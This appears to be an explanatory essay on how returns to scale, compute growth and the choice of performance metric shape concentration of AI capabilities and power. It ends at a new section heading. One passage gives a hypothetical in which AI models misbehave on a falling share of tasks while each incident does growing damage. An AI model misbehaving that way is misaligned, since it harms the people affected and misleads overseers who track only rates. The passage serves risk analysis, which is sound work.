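# Returns to scale in AI capabilities as an indicator of concentration risk

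## Returns to scale and the concentration of power

In economics, returns to scale describe how much a producer's output grows when it increases its inputs. The concept may help predict which AI capabilities will strengthen large firms and states against smaller actors, because a capability whose value rises steeply with resources should favour those who already have them. George Orwell gave an early version of this idea in his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*. He suggested that periods when the dominant weapon is expensive tend towards despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as expensive, and muskets and rifles as cheap.

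Software complicates Orwell's rule. A second battleship costs about as much as the first, but a copy of an AI model costs almost nothing, even though the original may be very expensive to build. The model's owner can also rent it out one question at a time.

### Returns to scale, economies of scale and economies of scope

Returns to scale measure how output changes when all inputs grow in the same proportion. When a producer doubles every input, returns are constant if output also doubles, increasing if it more than doubles, and decreasing if it less than doubles. In symbols, a production process F with inputs x has increasing returns if F(kx) > kF(x) for every k above 1.

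Economies of scale exist where the average cost of a unit falls as a producer makes more, usually because it spreads a large fixed cost over more units. Economies of scope exist where one producer can make several products more cheaply than separate producers could.

Suppose an AI company spends $100 million training a model and then $2 a year per user running it. Its average cost in the first year is $102 per user with one million users, but $3 with 100 million. A rival with an equally good model and one million users would lose $99 per user if it matched a price of $3. If the larger company then spends another $1 million adapting its model to check legal contracts, it enters that business for a hundredth of what a newcomer would spend on training alone, which is an economy of scope. The larger company's advantage in this example comes entirely from the fixed cost of training and doesn't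 require the model to improve with size.

Fixed costs do not make firms grow without limit, because people find it harder to work together as their numbers rise. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, give this a formula. They separate competence, which is how well workers perform tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers build on each other's output. In their illustrative economy, a firm of m workers with competence L and average coordination y produces, per worker:

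L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)

The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off quickly. The last term is the net cost of coordinating. When the coordination score y is below 1, output per worker peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1−y) − 1. A score of 0.75, which the paper assigns to ordinary specialists, gives a best size of six workers. A score of 0.9 gives about 16, and 0.97 gives about 57. Above 1 there is no peak, and larger firms always produce more per worker than smaller ones. Competence does not enter this formula, so a more skilled workforce raises output in firms of every size without favouring the large ones.

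This matters for AI because copies of one model could, in principle, hand work to each other without the losses that occur between human colleagues. Imas and colleagues treat whether they can as an open empirical question, and the evidence they collect so far suggests that coordination is still difficult. In tests from 2025, teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks across several workflows, and adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70 per cent. Researchers at OpenAI who run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems still find that the agents tend to end up working separately. These results may soon be out of date. If coordination improves past the threshold, the economic model predicts a sudden shift towards very large firms staffed mostly by AI, though its authors present this as a consequence of their assumptions,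 not a forecast.

### Compute, weights and data

AI developers pay for computation both to train models and to run them. Training compute is the total computation used to build a model, and inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs it. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the file, making the model "open-weight", so that anyone can download, run and modify it.

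The remaining relevant input is proprietary data, which one organisation holds and others cannot lawfully or practically obtain, such as search logs, medical records and tax files. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that Google is building health tools on data from its Fitbit devices and that Amazon is doing the same with data from its clinic business, One Medical. A startup can rent the same chips as Google, but money alone does not get it comparable health data, such as ten years of users' heart-rate records.

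### Diminishing returns and the largest spender

Each extra unit of training compute adds less capability than the one before, a pattern that researchers describe with fitted curves called scaling laws. These diminishing returns do not by themselves show that the biggest spender is mostly wasting its money or that smaller developers will do nearly as well, because the curves relate compute to performance and do not measure market share.

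Two hypothetical developers have models that cost the same to run. One spends $100 million on a model that completes 80 per cent of customers' tasks correctly, and its rival spends $1 billion on one that completes 88 per cent. The rival has spent ten times as much for a tenth more performance, which is a poor return in technical terms. But it can serve everybody, and if its price premium is slightly less than the extra eight percentage points are worth to each customer, every customer will choose it. Spread across 100 million customers, the additional $900 million comes to $9 each.

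*The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) connects this effect to the economist Sherwin Rosen's theory of superstars. Rosen showed that small differences in quality can produce very large differences in income where a producer can expand output cheaply and buyers prefer the best supplier. Such rewards are positional, meaning that they depend on being better than rivals rather than on reaching a given level. Lawsuits and auctions have positional rewards, but translating a restaurant menu does not, because a small, cheap model can do it well enough and a better one adds very little.

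How much buyers will pay for added quality is a separate unknown, and economic models often assume an answer. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), for example, assumes that each further improvement in quality adds less value than the last. It also assumes a single seller and leaves out the possibility that better models speed up the development of their successors. These simplifications are reasonable for a company planning a training budget but less reliable for judging concentration risk, because the cases that worry people most are those in which an advantage compounds or a small lead is enough to win the whole market.

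### Korinek and Vipra's analysis of the model market

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) apply this reasoning to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt to particular uses. They divide the costs into three parts. Pre-training, which creates the model, is a large fixed cost. The compute for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to one area of use, is a much smaller fixed cost for each area. Running the model is cheap by comparison. OpenAI was charging about $1 for 100,000 tokens (roughly, syllables) of GPT-4o's output, probably close to its own cost. High fixed costs and low running costs create economies of scale, and there are also economies of scope because one model can edit prose, check code and plan holidays.

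Korinek and Vipra base their argument for concentration mainly on the rising fixed cost of training. Spending on compute for leading models had been roughly tripling every year. If a market leaves $10 billion a year to pay for training, it can support ten firms when a competitive model costs $1 billion and only one when it costs $10 billion. But better models also enlarge the market, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether the market or the cost of training will grow faster. They add that early leaders also benefit because users are slow to switch, the leading laboratories have already secured scarce chips and staff, and a laboratory with better internal models may build the next model sooner. Network effects, which greatly helped social media companies, matter little here because one ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when another joins.

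Such predictions are hard to make, as the paper's history shows. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), its first version, found that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. At the time, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of all other models. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where users pick the better of two models' answers. The top two models were so close that the leader could expect to win about 55 per cent of comparisons between them. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in under 20 months, and prices across the industry barely covered running costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price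 falls to the cost of producing one more unit.

Other evidence pointed to concentration. ChatGPT and Microsoft's products built on OpenAI's models together took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. By one estimate, Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips on which developers train and run most models. Korinek and Vipra also warn against treating a price war as a sign of lasting competition. Many digital platform markets went through years of entry and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few firms. Firms had entered because they hoped to be among the survivors.

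Newer figures have not settled the matter. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries, counts 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of developers offering the best available quality at some price point rose from two to eight over three years, and most held that position for only a few months. These figures show no shake-out among developers. But the brief also reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026, and it predicts that the structural risks to competition will intensify.

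### The case against natural monopoly

A natural monopoly exists where one firm can supply a whole market more cheaply than two could. Economists call such costs subadditive and write the condition as C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is total cost and the quantities Q₁ and Q₂ add up to Q. Nineteenth-century railways are the usual example, since a second line between the same towns mostly duplicated the first.

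Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in their law review essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that AI lacks this structure. They point out that earlier warnings, including Korinek and Vipra's, predate the current generation of reasoning models and the rise of cheap open-weight competitors such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also argue that the cost of training, though high in absolute terms, is small relative to the market it opens up. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion a year to run OpenAI's models and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025.

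That comparison proves a slightly different claim from the one in the title. On these figures, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model and split the customers would spend $7 billion. Costs are therefore still subadditive, unless the single firm runs out of capacity. But duplication adds only about a sixth to the total cost, which revenue would easily cover. Several firms can survive in such a market, and that matters more for the question of concentration than the textbook definition does.

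Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is that followers can catch up for much less than the leaders spent. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Had the cost of laying track fallen that fast, a railway company that waited two years could have built a competing line for an eighth of the original price. Diminishing returns also help followers, because the last few points of performance are the most expensive, and a developer willing to do without them saves most of the money. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. The model far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. As critics pointed out, DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that came before the final training run, but Goldstein and Salib reply that imitators no longer need to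 repeat that research.

They also doubt that user data will entrench the leaders. Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. For this kind of training, good practice problems matter more than a large store of conversations. The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to, since Korinek and Vipra had already written that user data was not the main source of improvement.

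The essay sets aside the markets for chips and cloud computing, which are more concentrated than the market for models. It also compares revenue with the cost of a single training run, but a company that wants to stay in front has to pay for a new and usually larger run every generation. Both accounts are compatible with a market in which a few firms lead and many others trail by some months. Goldstein and Salib count roughly four firms at the front and think this may be close to ideal for innovation. Their disagreement with Korinek and Vipra is largely about how much valuable work only the newest model can do. If customers are content with last year's model, followers keep the leaders in check, but if the reward depends on being ahead of rivals, a six-month lead may capture nearly all of it.

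### Owning a capability and renting it

A capability is concentrated when few organisations can produce it, while power is concentrated when few people can decide what everyone else is able to do. Neither implies the other, mainly because organisations can rent access to models they did not build. *AI and the Economy* (2026) cites the telehealth company Medvi, which *The New York Times* reported was on course for about $1.8 billion in annual revenue with two employees. A company of that size does not train frontier models, but it can use their capabilities at a price that reflects the cost of running a model rather than building one.

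Unlike the buyer of Orwell's rifle, a customer who uses a model on someone else's servers has access only as long as the owner allows. The owner can raise the price, slow the service, keep the best version for favoured customers or end the contract. OpenAI gave some companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a firm that sells access to its AI infrastructure while running an application that competes with its own customers. The firm chooses the price of access and the quality of service each customer gets. Its incentive to give rivals worse service grows with the profit margin on its own application and shrinks as it earns more from selling access.

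Developers of powerful models can themselves depend on the companies that own the computing infrastructure. ChatGPT's popularity left OpenAI with enormous computing bills, and in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and cloud credits. In return, as Corrigan recounts, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, gained a licence to use its models, and was to take 75 per cent of its profits until it had recovered the investment and 49 per cent after that. The terms reflect that Microsoft's data centres were harder to replace than OpenAI's widely admired model.

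An AI supplier's power over its customers depends on their alternatives. Where several suppliers offer similar models, a customer who loses one can move to another, and Narayanan and Kapur note in *Up the Stack* that software for routing requests between suppliers has made this easy. They expect lock-in to come from products built on top of models. A company that replaced an AI agent after it had worked with every team for a year would lose knowledge that nobody had written down. Open-weight models protect users more than the ability to switch suppliers does, because nobody can take back a file that a user has already downloaded. But users still need hardware to run the model, and they have no right to the next version.

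States face the same problem on a larger scale. The OECD brief warns that countries which import AI services may become more productive but also exposed to price rises, service disruptions, export controls and selective access. Fierce competition between suppliers does not guarantee that power stays dispersed. Goldstein and Salib sketch a scenario for 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year at profit margins of about 1 per cent, and together have automated about 6 per cent of the world economy. They describe these companies as immensely powerful, although none has monopoly power in the economist's sense.

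### Four questions for particular capabilities

The market for general-purpose models is an average over many different uses. Whether a particular capability is likely to strengthen those who already have resources depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does value keep rising with spending? If it levels off at a modest budget, small actors can reach the plateau and additional money buys little. The relevant quantity is what the owner gains from the capability, which may keep climbing after test scores flatten, or flatten while they climb.

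2. Which input is scarce, and can others buy it? Compute is for sale to most buyers with enough money, apart from those under export controls. A tax authority's records are not for sale, and an input that no rival can buy may protect its holder even when the holder spends very little.

3. Can others copy the result, and how fast? They may reproduce published methods, download open weights, or train a cheap model on an expensive one's answers. The lag, meaning the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in one that anyone can run, has to be set against how long the owner needs to turn a temporary lead into something permanent.

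4. Does the reward go to the best, or to everyone above a threshold? A hospital that wants legible discharge letters needs a model that is good enough. Two armies trying to break into each other's networks each need to be better than the other, and neither gains much from a tool that both of them have.

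## Whether developers with small budgets catch up

Researchers at MIT have modelled competition in AI as a race between two simplified developers. A frontier developer trains the most capable models and keeps raising its spending on compute. A fixed-budget developer spends the same amount every year, so it improves only as chips get cheaper and others discover better methods that it can use. The frontier developer always has more compute, and the ratio of its compute to the other developer's grows without limit. Whether its lead in performance also grows depends on how compute turns into performance and on how one measures performance.

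### A shrinking gap in prediction error

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the fixed-budget developer eventually comes close to catching up. They measure performance by loss, which is a language model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. They relate loss L to training compute C with a scaling law from earlier research:

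L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is error that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other term is reducible, but to halve it, a developer needs 2^(1/0.155), or nearly 90 times, as much compute.

Effective compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. A developer with a fixed budget therefore multiplies its effective compute by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 each year. The frontier developer also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 3.92 × 3.57, or about 14.

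Suppose that both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations. Their reducible loss is then 1070 × (10^20)^(−0.155) = 0.85, and after t years the gap between them is:

0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap starts at zero and widens at first, because the frontier developer's loss falls faster. But the frontier developer soon has little reducible loss left, while its rival still has plenty. The gap is widest at the moment when both losses are falling at the same speed. Writing g_h, g_a and g_i for the yearly growth factors of hardware, algorithms and investment, and α for the exponent 0.155, that moment is:

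t = ln[ ln(g_h·g_a·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_a) ] / (α · ln g_i)

Here the two inner logarithms are 2.64 and 1.37. Their ratio is 1.93, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.658. Dividing 0.658 by 0.155 × 1.27 gives 3.34 years.

| Years from start | Fixed-budget developer's spending on a model | Frontier developer's spending on a model | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $3,570 | 0.123 |
| 3.34 | $1,000 | $70,000 | 0.202 |
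| 5 | $1,000 | $580,000 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $336 million | 0.088 |
| 15 | $1,000 | $195 billion | 0.034 |

At the peak, the frontier model gives the correct token a probability that is, on geometric average, about 22 per cent higher than its rival does. After 15 years the difference is about 3 per cent, although the frontier developer is spending 195 million times as much.

Years are counted from when the budget in question was enough to build a leading model, which for $1,000 was about 2017. The timing of the peak does not depend on starting compute, so two developers who both began with $1 million would also be furthest apart after 3.34 years, though by only 0.07. The timing does depend heavily on the exponent, and an older estimate of 0.057 moves the peak to about nine years. The pace of shared progress is also uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues,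 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but its results for different families of models range from no fall to fiftyfold. A factor of 6 instead of 2.8 would bring the peak forward to 2.4 years and lower it to 0.15.

A developer can be close to the frontier in loss and still be years behind. With these growth rates, the fixed-budget developer takes t years to reach the loss that the frontier developer reached in 0.52t years, so it is 4.8 years behind after ten years and 7.2 years behind after 15. The delay grows even as the gap in loss shrinks, because each additional year at the frontier reduces loss by less than the year before.

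Gundlach and colleagues also looked for convergence in real models. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models available on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Among models of a fixed size, however, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. The result for low-priced models is also better evidence about what customers can buy than about what developers with small budgets can train, because a company that spends billions on research can sell a small model for very little.

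### Meek and mighty metrics

Loss is hard to interpret because it measures how well a model predicts the next word, which is not what people buy models for. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) therefore ask in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* which other performance measures would show the same convergence. All three people who wrote the earlier paper also worked on this one.

They treat a metric as a curve P(C) that gives performance at each level of training compute. They require the curve to be smooth and never to fall as compute rises, since a developer whose larger model turns out worse can simply keep using the old one. A metric is "meek" if, for any two growth rates b > a > 1 and any starting compute C₀,

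P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t → ∞.

On some performance metrics, two developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates end up with practically the same performance. A metric that meets the basic requirements but lacks this property is "mighty". On a mighty metric, the gap between the developers never closes, although it may settle at a constant size instead of growing.

Every metric with an upper limit is meek. A curve that keeps rising but cannot pass a ceiling must converge on some value, and because both developers' compute grows without limit, both converge on the same one. The frontier developer gets close to it sooner and then has little room left to improve. Test scores between 0 and 100 per cent behave this way, as does loss, which cannot fall below 1.7 in the formula above.

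Metrics without a ceiling are usually mighty, but a few grow slowly enough to be meek. The dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If performance equals log C, the gap in the earlier example grows by 1.27 every year. If performance equals log log C, both developers' scores keep rising, but the gap settles at ln(2.64/1.37), about 0.66. For metrics that grow even more slowly, such as the square root of log log C, the gap shrinks to zero. Formally, an unbounded metric is meek if and only if P(C)/log log C tends to zero, provided that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.

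This exception has little practical importance because log log C grows so slowly. To raise it by 0.7, a developer has to square its compute, for example from 10^26 operations to 10^52. It is hard to think of a useful measure that grows more slowly than that without ever levelling off. In practice, then, whether developers with small budgets catch up depends on whether the measure of interest has a ceiling. The same is true if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though convergence then takes longer.

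### One capability measured in two ways

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use the same AI models to write the same kind of code. One has to check the code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible within each interval. Her metric cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the difference she finds between expensive and cheap models shrinks over time. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the model can finish with an acceptable risk of failure. His metric has no ceiling, so he will keep benefiting from larger models.

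The same split appears whenever small errors matter. If a task requires T correct tokens in a row, and each is an independent draw, the probability of success is about e^(−LT), where L is now only the reducible loss. When the error rate is small, it is roughly LT. Accuracy has a ceiling and is therefore meek. Engineers often measure reliability in nines instead (99 per cent is two nines, 99.9 per cent is three). The number of nines is the logarithm of 1/error, which rises in a straight line with log C and is therefore mighty. Each additional nine takes about 2.8 million times as much effective compute. At the growth rates in Gundlach and colleagues' model, the frontier developer needs 5.6 years to add a nine and the fixed-budget developer needs 10.9.

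In the $1,000 example, the loss gap after 15 years is only 0.034, but the frontier developer's reducible loss is about 19 times smaller than its rival's. Somebody drafting a few letters wouldn't notice the difference. But a company that processes a billion payments a year would make a million mistakes at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and about 50,000 at a rate 19 times lower.

Chess gives a cleaner example. Rating systems assign each player a strength, and a player with strength x beats one with strength y with probability x/(x+y), leaving draws aside. If a human champion has strength 1, an engine with strength 100 wins 99 per cent of games against him, and an engine with strength 1,000 wins 99.9 per cent. The stronger engine is hardly worth paying for to play against a human, and a cheap smartphone can already defeat the world champion. But the stronger engine wins 91 per cent of games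 against the weaker one. Developers with small budgets can therefore catch up in win rate against a fixed opponent. In studies of several board games, however, strength has grown as a power of compute, so developers with more compute keep their lead in strength as long as nobody reaches perfect play.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a practical form of the second engineer's measure in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time that humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each AI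 model on the tasks, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI runs, which is usually much less.

A simple calculation shows why the horizon, the length of task an AI model can complete, has no ceiling. Suppose that a task consists of independent steps and the model has a chance ε of error on each. The longest task it completes with probability q has about −ln(q)/ε steps, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. For q = 50 per cent, an error rate of 1 per cent allows 69 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent allows 693. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent, a gain of less than one percentage point, therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

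Fogelson and colleagues publish the constants for a stylised comparison that starts with the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The frontier horizon doubles every seven months, and the fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55 per cent of the speed. Working through their constants gives these results:

| Years after GPT-4 | Horizon, frontier | Horizon, fixed budget | Success on a four-hour task, frontier | Success on a four-hour task, fixed budget |
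|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |
| 15 | 5.4 million hours | 1,750 hours | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

The success rates and the horizons come from the same underlying trend, but the gap shrinks to half a percentage point on the four-hour task and becomes absurdly large when measured in hours of work. The last row shows why the exercise is meant as an illustration and not a forecast, since 5.4 million hours is more than six centuries.

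The trend is fairly well established. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take human testers, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain, and one plausible systematic error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Recent progress may be faster than the stylised curve. METR's original data suggested that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four in 2024. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

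It is less clear how well the horizon describes ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. So even the second engineer may get less from the frontier than the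 horizon suggests, if his tasks need judgement that does not improve with benchmark scores.

### The choice of metric as a judgement about value

There is no mathematical way to decide which column of the table matters, because any unbounded measure can be converted into a bounded one that ranks models in the same order. For example, if P is a model's horizon in hours, P/(P+4) gives the same ranking but never exceeds 1. Horizons of 67 and 14,300 hours score 0.94 and 0.9997 on this scale, so a gap that is large in hours becomes small. No experiment could show that either scale is the true measure of capability.

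Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this problem affects every existing measure of AI. One more degree on a thermometer is always the same amount of extra heat, but benchmark scores, chess ratings and time horizons have no equal units of capability. If capability rose in proportion to the time horizon, he points out, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, supports part of this argument with a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time a human needs for it rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

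This criticism weakens claims about the exact size of a gap more than the distinction between meek and mighty. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability index that rises linearly with log compute. The index also predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Plotted against time, the index appears to rise steadily while the horizon appears to grow explosively. But both grow faster than log log C, so both are mighty as long as these relationships hold. Only a ceiling would reverse this result, and whether there is one depends on what the user needs.

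Whether developers with small budgets catch up is easy to judge for some purposes, such as translating a menu. For others, people disagree about what to count. In a hypothetical example from Fogelson and colleagues, the share of tasks on which AI models misbehave halves every year, but the damage from each incident triples because the models have more power. Expected harm then grows by half every year even as the rate of misbehaviour falls towards zero, so a regulator who tracked only the rate would conclude that the problem was going away.

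### Positional rewards and the years before convergence

Positional rewards, which depend on a developer's rank, can keep going to the frontier developer even on a meek metric, because it can stay slightly ahead while the scores converge. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a frontier developer scoring 99.99 per cent wins the whole contract over a rival scoring 99.98. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't describe such rewards, because it treats performance as a function of one developer's compute, while rank depends on every developer's compute.

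Chance softens this conclusion. If the government tests both models on a few hundred questions, luck will decide between scores that close, and the smaller developer can expect to win nearly half the contracts. The larger developer's advantage depends on whether the contest can detect the remaining difference, and even a direct contest can stop detecting it. Lewis describes how the best chess engines make so few mistakes that games between them from the normal starting position would end in draw after draw, so organisers have to use deliberately unbalanced positions to find out which engine is better. War and litigation are less likely to run into this limit, since the participants look for situations that their opponents have not prepared for. Gundlach and colleagues concede that in such adversarial settings the player with faster-growing compute might keep pulling away.

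A more general difficulty is that the theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity, and on every meek metric where a gap appears, it widens before it closes. In the stylised METR comparison, the gap on four-hour tasks stays above ten percentage points for nearly eight years, from around the end of 2024 to late 2032, and peaks at about 47 points in early 2028, even though this metric favours small developers in the long run. When Gundlach and colleagues modelled jobs that require several correct answers in a row, the large developer's advantage lasted longer with each extra answer. If an owner needs only two or three years to sign up a whole industry or win a war, a gap that closes in the 2030s closes too late to prevent it.

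The frontier developer may also stop spending before then. In the $1,000 example, it has to pay $195 billion for a single model by year 15, which it will do only if revenue keeps up. Gundlach and colleagues find that a slowdown or halt in spending growth after five years makes little difference to the loss gap, because by then additional compute reduces loss very little. It would make a large difference on a mighty metric. If the frontier developer's spending stopped growing, both developers' compute would grow at the same rate, and the ratio between them would stay constant.

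### Secret methods, new training data and inference

Both papers assume that every developer benefits equally from better algorithms, but frontier developers have good reason to prevent this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

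The $1,000 example shows how much secrecy could matter. If the frontier developer still gains a factor of 2.8 a year from algorithms, but only enough leaks out to give its rival a factor of 1.5, the loss gap peaks at 0.37 instead of 0.20 and is still 0.15 after 15 years. It takes 28 years to shrink to the 0.034 that the original model reached in 15. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap on a meek metric still closes eventually as long as some progress is shared. They say this also holds if better algorithms help large developers more than small ones, as evidence examined in the next section suggests. For most decisions, though, the 13-year delay matters more than whether the gap eventually closes.

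A change in training data could undermine the argument more thoroughly. The constant 1.7 in the loss formula is a property of human writing, and the two developers converge because both are approaching perfect imitation of the same text. But developers now also train models through reinforcement learning and on text that other models have written. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their model applies to AI systems that train on data they generate themselves or select as they go. In such cases, they write, the question becomes what a model learns rather than how well it learns. A frontier developer that can afford to generate millions of difficult problems may be teaching its model things that a fixed-budget developer's data doesn't contain, and the ceiling on imitating human text wouldn't apply to those things.

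Even on human text, average loss can hide important differences. Very few tokens in a large collection of writing depend on arithmetic, so a model that can add may have almost the same loss as one that cannot. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how many tokens an ideal observer would need to tell two models apart with 95 per cent confidence, which is 2.65 divided by the loss gap. They present the growth in this number as further evidence of convergence, but in the $1,000 example it rises only from 13 tokens when the gap is widest to 79 tokens, or about a paragraph, after 15 years. A human reader would need far more text, but the models remain distinguishable.

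Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a given model falls ninefold a year. A user with a small, fixed budget who only wants to run a model, not train one, could then run a model nine times as large each year. A developer with a fixed budget progresses much more slowly, because training a model ten times as large in the most efficient way takes about a hundred times the compute. Eventually the user could afford to run the best model in existence, but only if its owner sells access or publishes the weights, which the owner can refuse to do.

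Developers can also use inference compute to let a model think for longer or try a problem many times. With repeated attempts and a reliable way to check the answers, the chance of at least one success rises towards 100 per cent, so this success rate is another meek metric. METR's time horizon has no theoretical limit, but so far it too has shown sharply diminishing returns to extra inference. Fogelson and colleagues leave open what happens when a rich actor uses its inference budget to do more tasks rather than to do each one better. This may be the most important case for the concentration of power. An intelligence agency that can afford to run a million copies of a model can read 10,000 times as many documents as a newspaper that can afford a hundred copies of the same model. Accuracy on each document is bounded, but the agency can keep adding documents until it runs out of ones worth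 reading.

### Compute controls and dangerous capabilities

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to hold back rivals, mainly China. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the long-run effect of these controls depends on whether the capability that matters has a ceiling. Limiting a rival's compute can keep the rival behind for as long as the limits last if there is no ceiling, but only delays it from catching up if there is one.

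Delaying a developer with a fixed budget may still be worthwhile. With Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates, this developer reaches in year 9.7 the level of performance that the frontier developer reaches in year 5. If export controls denied it all improvements in hardware, but it could still copy better algorithms, it would get there in year 12.8, about three years later. A state that responded by spending more would get there sooner, and one that also lost access to new algorithms would never get there.

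Some dangerous capabilities do most of their harm once a model crosses a fixed threshold, and further improvement adds little to the danger. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reliably helping a user to reproduce a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign, and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Many small developers may therefore eventually acquire a capability that only a few large ones have today, and a policy that relies on supervising those few would then stop working. Other aspects of misuse, such as the number of targets an attacker can reach and the ability to adapt to defenders, have no such limit, so the best-funded attackers would keep their lead in them.

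Rules that identify dangerous models by training compute can miss equally capable models trained later with less compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that American policy has focused on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and European policy on those above 10^25. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, in five years a developer can match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using about 6 × 10^23, far below both thresholds. Regulators could lower the thresholds every year, but they would then have to supervise many more developers.

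Gundlach and colleagues call the period before developers with small budgets catch up a "governance window". While only a few organisations have the most capable models, governments can regulate those organisations directly, and the organisations can study the risks before the same capabilities become common. Gundlach and colleagues also describe the window as a risk, because it gives small groups time to accumulate power and influence.

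## Compute and know-how in 809 language models

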